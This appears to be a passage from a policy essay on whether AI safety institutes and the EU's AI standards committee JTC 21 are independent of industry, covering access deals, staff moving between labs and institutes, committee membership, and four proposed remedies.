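Iyer (2024) explained in *From Safety to Innovation* that critics worry about the safety institutes in particular because the institutes need good relations with companies to get access to their models. In August 2024, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. A company that disliked a report could give the testers less time with its next model, without breaking any law or offering a reason. But the company would also lose some of the free testing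 by people who can draw on the government's knowledge of weapons.

No company is known to have persuaded an institute to soften or withhold a finding. The institutes have also published results that were unflattering to developers. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released the results of their joint tests of a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to which Anthropic had given them access. The American testers reported that they had bypassed the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

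In May 2024, UK AISI tested five leading models and reported that their safeguards were highly vulnerable to basic attacks. It identified the models only by colours, so a company choosing between them could not use the finding. In 2025, the American centre named the models of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and described them as less capable than American ones and far easier to hijack. This is poor evidence of the centre's independence, however, because DeepSeek had not given the centre private access that it could withdraw, and Washington regards the company as a rival.

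The clearest known case of a withheld report involves politics. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published the results of an October 2024 exercise in which testers found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave. According to people involved, NIST held the report back because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

The lack of known cases of companies pressuring institutes is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Institutes normally show a developer their findings before publishing them, because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether the institute changed the wording after the developer saw it. An institute could let them check by publishing the earlier version once the developer has fixed the flaw.

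People also move between the companies and the institutes. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist, came from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of safety at the American institute. Elizabeth Kelly, that institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. The institutes need people who have trained large models and know where the weaknesses are likely to be. Moves to companies are more awkward, because a tester who hopes for a job at a laboratory has a reason to judge its models leniently. But a sensible laboratory might equally want to hire a tester who exposed flaws in its models.

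Kwak thinks these moves between regulators and industry matter even if nobody does anyone a favour, because officials start to see the industry's representatives as their own future selves. He cited a count of 148 former employees of American financial regulators who registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for AI laboratories and institutes, although public profiles would make it easy.

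Membership of NIST's AI consortium is weaker evidence of dependence on industry than employment ties are. More than 200 organisations joined when it began in February 2024, including the leading developers but also universities and campaign groups. Members can give their views, but NIST's staff decide what goes into its documents.

### Who drafts Europe's AI standards

Companies have a more direct role in JTC 21, the committee drafting the EU's AI standards. The committee does not publish its membership, and under its rules of conduct participants should not reveal one another's identity. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, made its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025). It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others identified as participants in colleagues' posts or conference biographies.

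Of the 143 people identified, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 represented universities or think tanks, and 13 represented civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations, and Microsoft had four current employees on the list.

Corporate Europe Observatory accepted that its list of committee members was incomplete, and the Commission told it that more than 200 experts were involved. With exactly 200 members, the industry share would be between 39%, if none of the 57 missing members came from companies or consultancies, and 68%, if all of them did. Consultants have a reason to mention the committee online, because they want clients, and that would push up the 55% share found in the list, though Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to think that one kind of member was likelier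 than another to mention it.

The European Commission conceded at the time that industry still had a majority. But in February 2026 it cited a 2025 questionnaire to the European Ombudsman, run by a group within JTC 21, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both counts could be right, because company employees would be only 38% of Corporate Europe Observatory's list if its 24 consultants counted as independents. The dispute is about how to classify consultants, who do not have to disclose who is paying them.

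Headcounts also don't show who does the work. A member of one national committee said that about 20 people follow the drafting and at most five write the text. Another expert described an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who all turned out to have the same line manager.

The argument over the management standard ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of influence than any count. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor on the subject. Large American companies, which had strength in numbers, pressed the committee to adopt it for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it deals with an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The committee instead agreed to go through it line by line and depart from it where necessary, and the Commission later ruled the international standard unsuitable.

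But the quarrel delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and some of those involved suspected that this suited the companies. The delay to the standards later helped postpone the law itself. An observer cannot easily tell a deliberate delay from an honest disagreement, especially when the committee keeps its minutes private.

A smaller dispute fits Kwak's theory quite well. The international committee's definition of risk would have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit. An expert who sat on both committees said nobody on the international one had challenged the definition until JTC 21 had to use it in a legal setting. Engineers from many companies had evidently found it normal.

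### Regulators that hire and regulators that borrow

Most of the evidence suggests that the ICO kept experts of its own, though its partnership with the Turing could have left it without any. It had a research fellow in AI at the time, and two months after *Explaining decisions made with AI* came out, it published separate guidance on AI and data protection. Since then, its staff have audited AI recruitment tools and drafted the 2026 guidance on automated decisions without naming an outside co-author.

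It is harder to tell what the ICO learned from the Turing. A fellowship is temporary, and the fellow takes his knowledge with him when he leaves. The ICO's account of the recruitment audits did not mention the joint guidance, although the auditors were looking at unexplained decisions, which the two bodies had worked on for more than two years. If the ICO's staff had absorbed that work, the account would probably have mentioned it. This evidence suggests that the partnership did not weaken the regulator's own expertise, but did not add much to it either.

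Other British regulators differ mainly in what they can afford. Ofcom has about 60 AI specialists, and the competition regulator began building a data and technology unit in 2018. The equality regulator could not do the same because its budget has been shrinking, so it is much more likely to need outside experts.

The Turing's 2022 study *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* drew on what staff at British regulators said they needed, and recommended that the regulators share a hub for research, advice and training. It said the hub should be politically independent and a centre of excellence in AI, a description that largely fitted the Turing itself.

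A shared hub makes sense for small regulators, because ten bodies cannot each hire a specialist in testing language models. But it would put all the expertise in one place. If the Turing had hosted such a hub in its public policy programme, every regulator that used it would have risked losing that expertise when the programme lost its leaders in 2025. The government instead offered regulators £10 million in February 2024 to develop their own skills and tools. In May 2024, a House of Commons committee called the sum clearly insufficient.

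The EU's AI Office builds expertise by reviewing standards that others write, which takes fewer resources than writing them. The Commission has often paid outside consultants to assess draft standards, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff, with help from the Joint Research Centre. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft that JTC 21 had produced. They found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The Commission says the review confirmed that it had the expertise for the final assessment.

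That is the Commission's assessment of itself, and the real test will come when it has to reject a standard that companies are waiting for. The choice did remove one conflict of interest, because the consultancy Ernst & Young, which had assessed earlier standards for the Commission, has staff on JTC 21 and clients in the industry.

### Guston's boundary organisations

The political scientist David Guston offered a more hopeful view of bodies that stand between two sides. Writing around 2000, he took up the argument, associated with Sheila Jasanoff, that people draw the line between science and policy as they go along. He observed that some bodies have the job of managing that line. Such a "boundary organisation" answers to both scientists and officials. Scientists can punish it by refusing to take part, and officials by withdrawing money. Both can trust it because it cannot please one for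 long at the expense of the other.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows that research can remain independent even with industry money. Since 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency and motor manufacturers have shared its costs about equally, while independent scientists choose and review the research. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry critics had attacked the studies, but the reanalysis largely upheld their findings.

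The AI safety institutes meet only half of Guston's condition, because they answer to ministers but no scientific body can overrule them or demand an explanation. Other researchers can criticise their published methods but cannot repeat their tests on unreleased models. Researchers studying exhaust, by contrast, could buy a car and measure the air around it. Guston's scheme covers politics and science, but AI testing also involves developers, who control access to unreleased models.

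The best argument against keeping companies at a distance is that the institutes could then test only products already on sale, so their warnings would come too late for the first users. It is more useful to ask how the institutes can keep their access to unreleased products while making it harder for companies to use that access as a bargaining chip.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would cost or leave undone |
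|---|---|---|
| A legal right to test models | A company could no longer cut access after an unwelcome report | Testers would still need skilled staff and help from the company's engineers |
| A waiting period before joining a company | Testers would have less reason to please a future employer | Institutes would find it harder to recruit |
| Published interests | Outsiders could see who pays the people drafting a text | Publication changes nobody's vote |
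| Paid places for civil society | Poorer groups could afford to stay until the end | They would remain a minority |

A legal right of access would help the safety institutes most, because companies could no longer retaliate against them. The EU already has such a right, but its AI Office has only a few dozen people to use it. A right to test a model is of little use without the expertise to run the tests.

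Waiting periods are the least attractive of the four. British rules can already delay a senior official's next job by up to two years. A delay that long gives an engineer in her thirties a strong reason never to join, because she would also be taking a pay cut and her knowledge of current models would be out of date in a year. A ban on testing the models of a former or future employer would probably remove most of the conflict and deter far fewer recruits.

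Publishing members' interests ought to be easy, and the Commission's case against it for JTC 21 is unconvincing. Corporate Europe Observatory had suggested rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude AI companies and deprive the committee of their knowledge. That is a good reason not to exclude people, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, because a consultant can name his clients and still attend. The Commission's only comment on disclosure itself was that someone would have to assess its effect on the standards bodies' business model.

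The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission's review of standards is meaningful, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. The public's right to the committee's minutes remains doubtful. The Ombudsman had pointed out in April, in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), that the Court of Justice has ruled only on finished standards.

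Paid places address the problem Wagner described. Most of the experts whom the Ada Lovelace Institute consulted for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) thought civil society groups faced prohibitive barriers to taking part in JTC 21, including the time required and the complexity of the process. One participant from a non-profit group waited nine months to get access to the documents. The EU pays a total of about €4.2 million a year to four organisations that represent consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses, but that covers all kinds of standards, from toys to lifts.

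None of the four has a vote, but the small business group chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and a trade union representative chairs the one on inclusiveness. If only five people write a text, a paid expert among them probably has more influence than a delegation that only votes on it.
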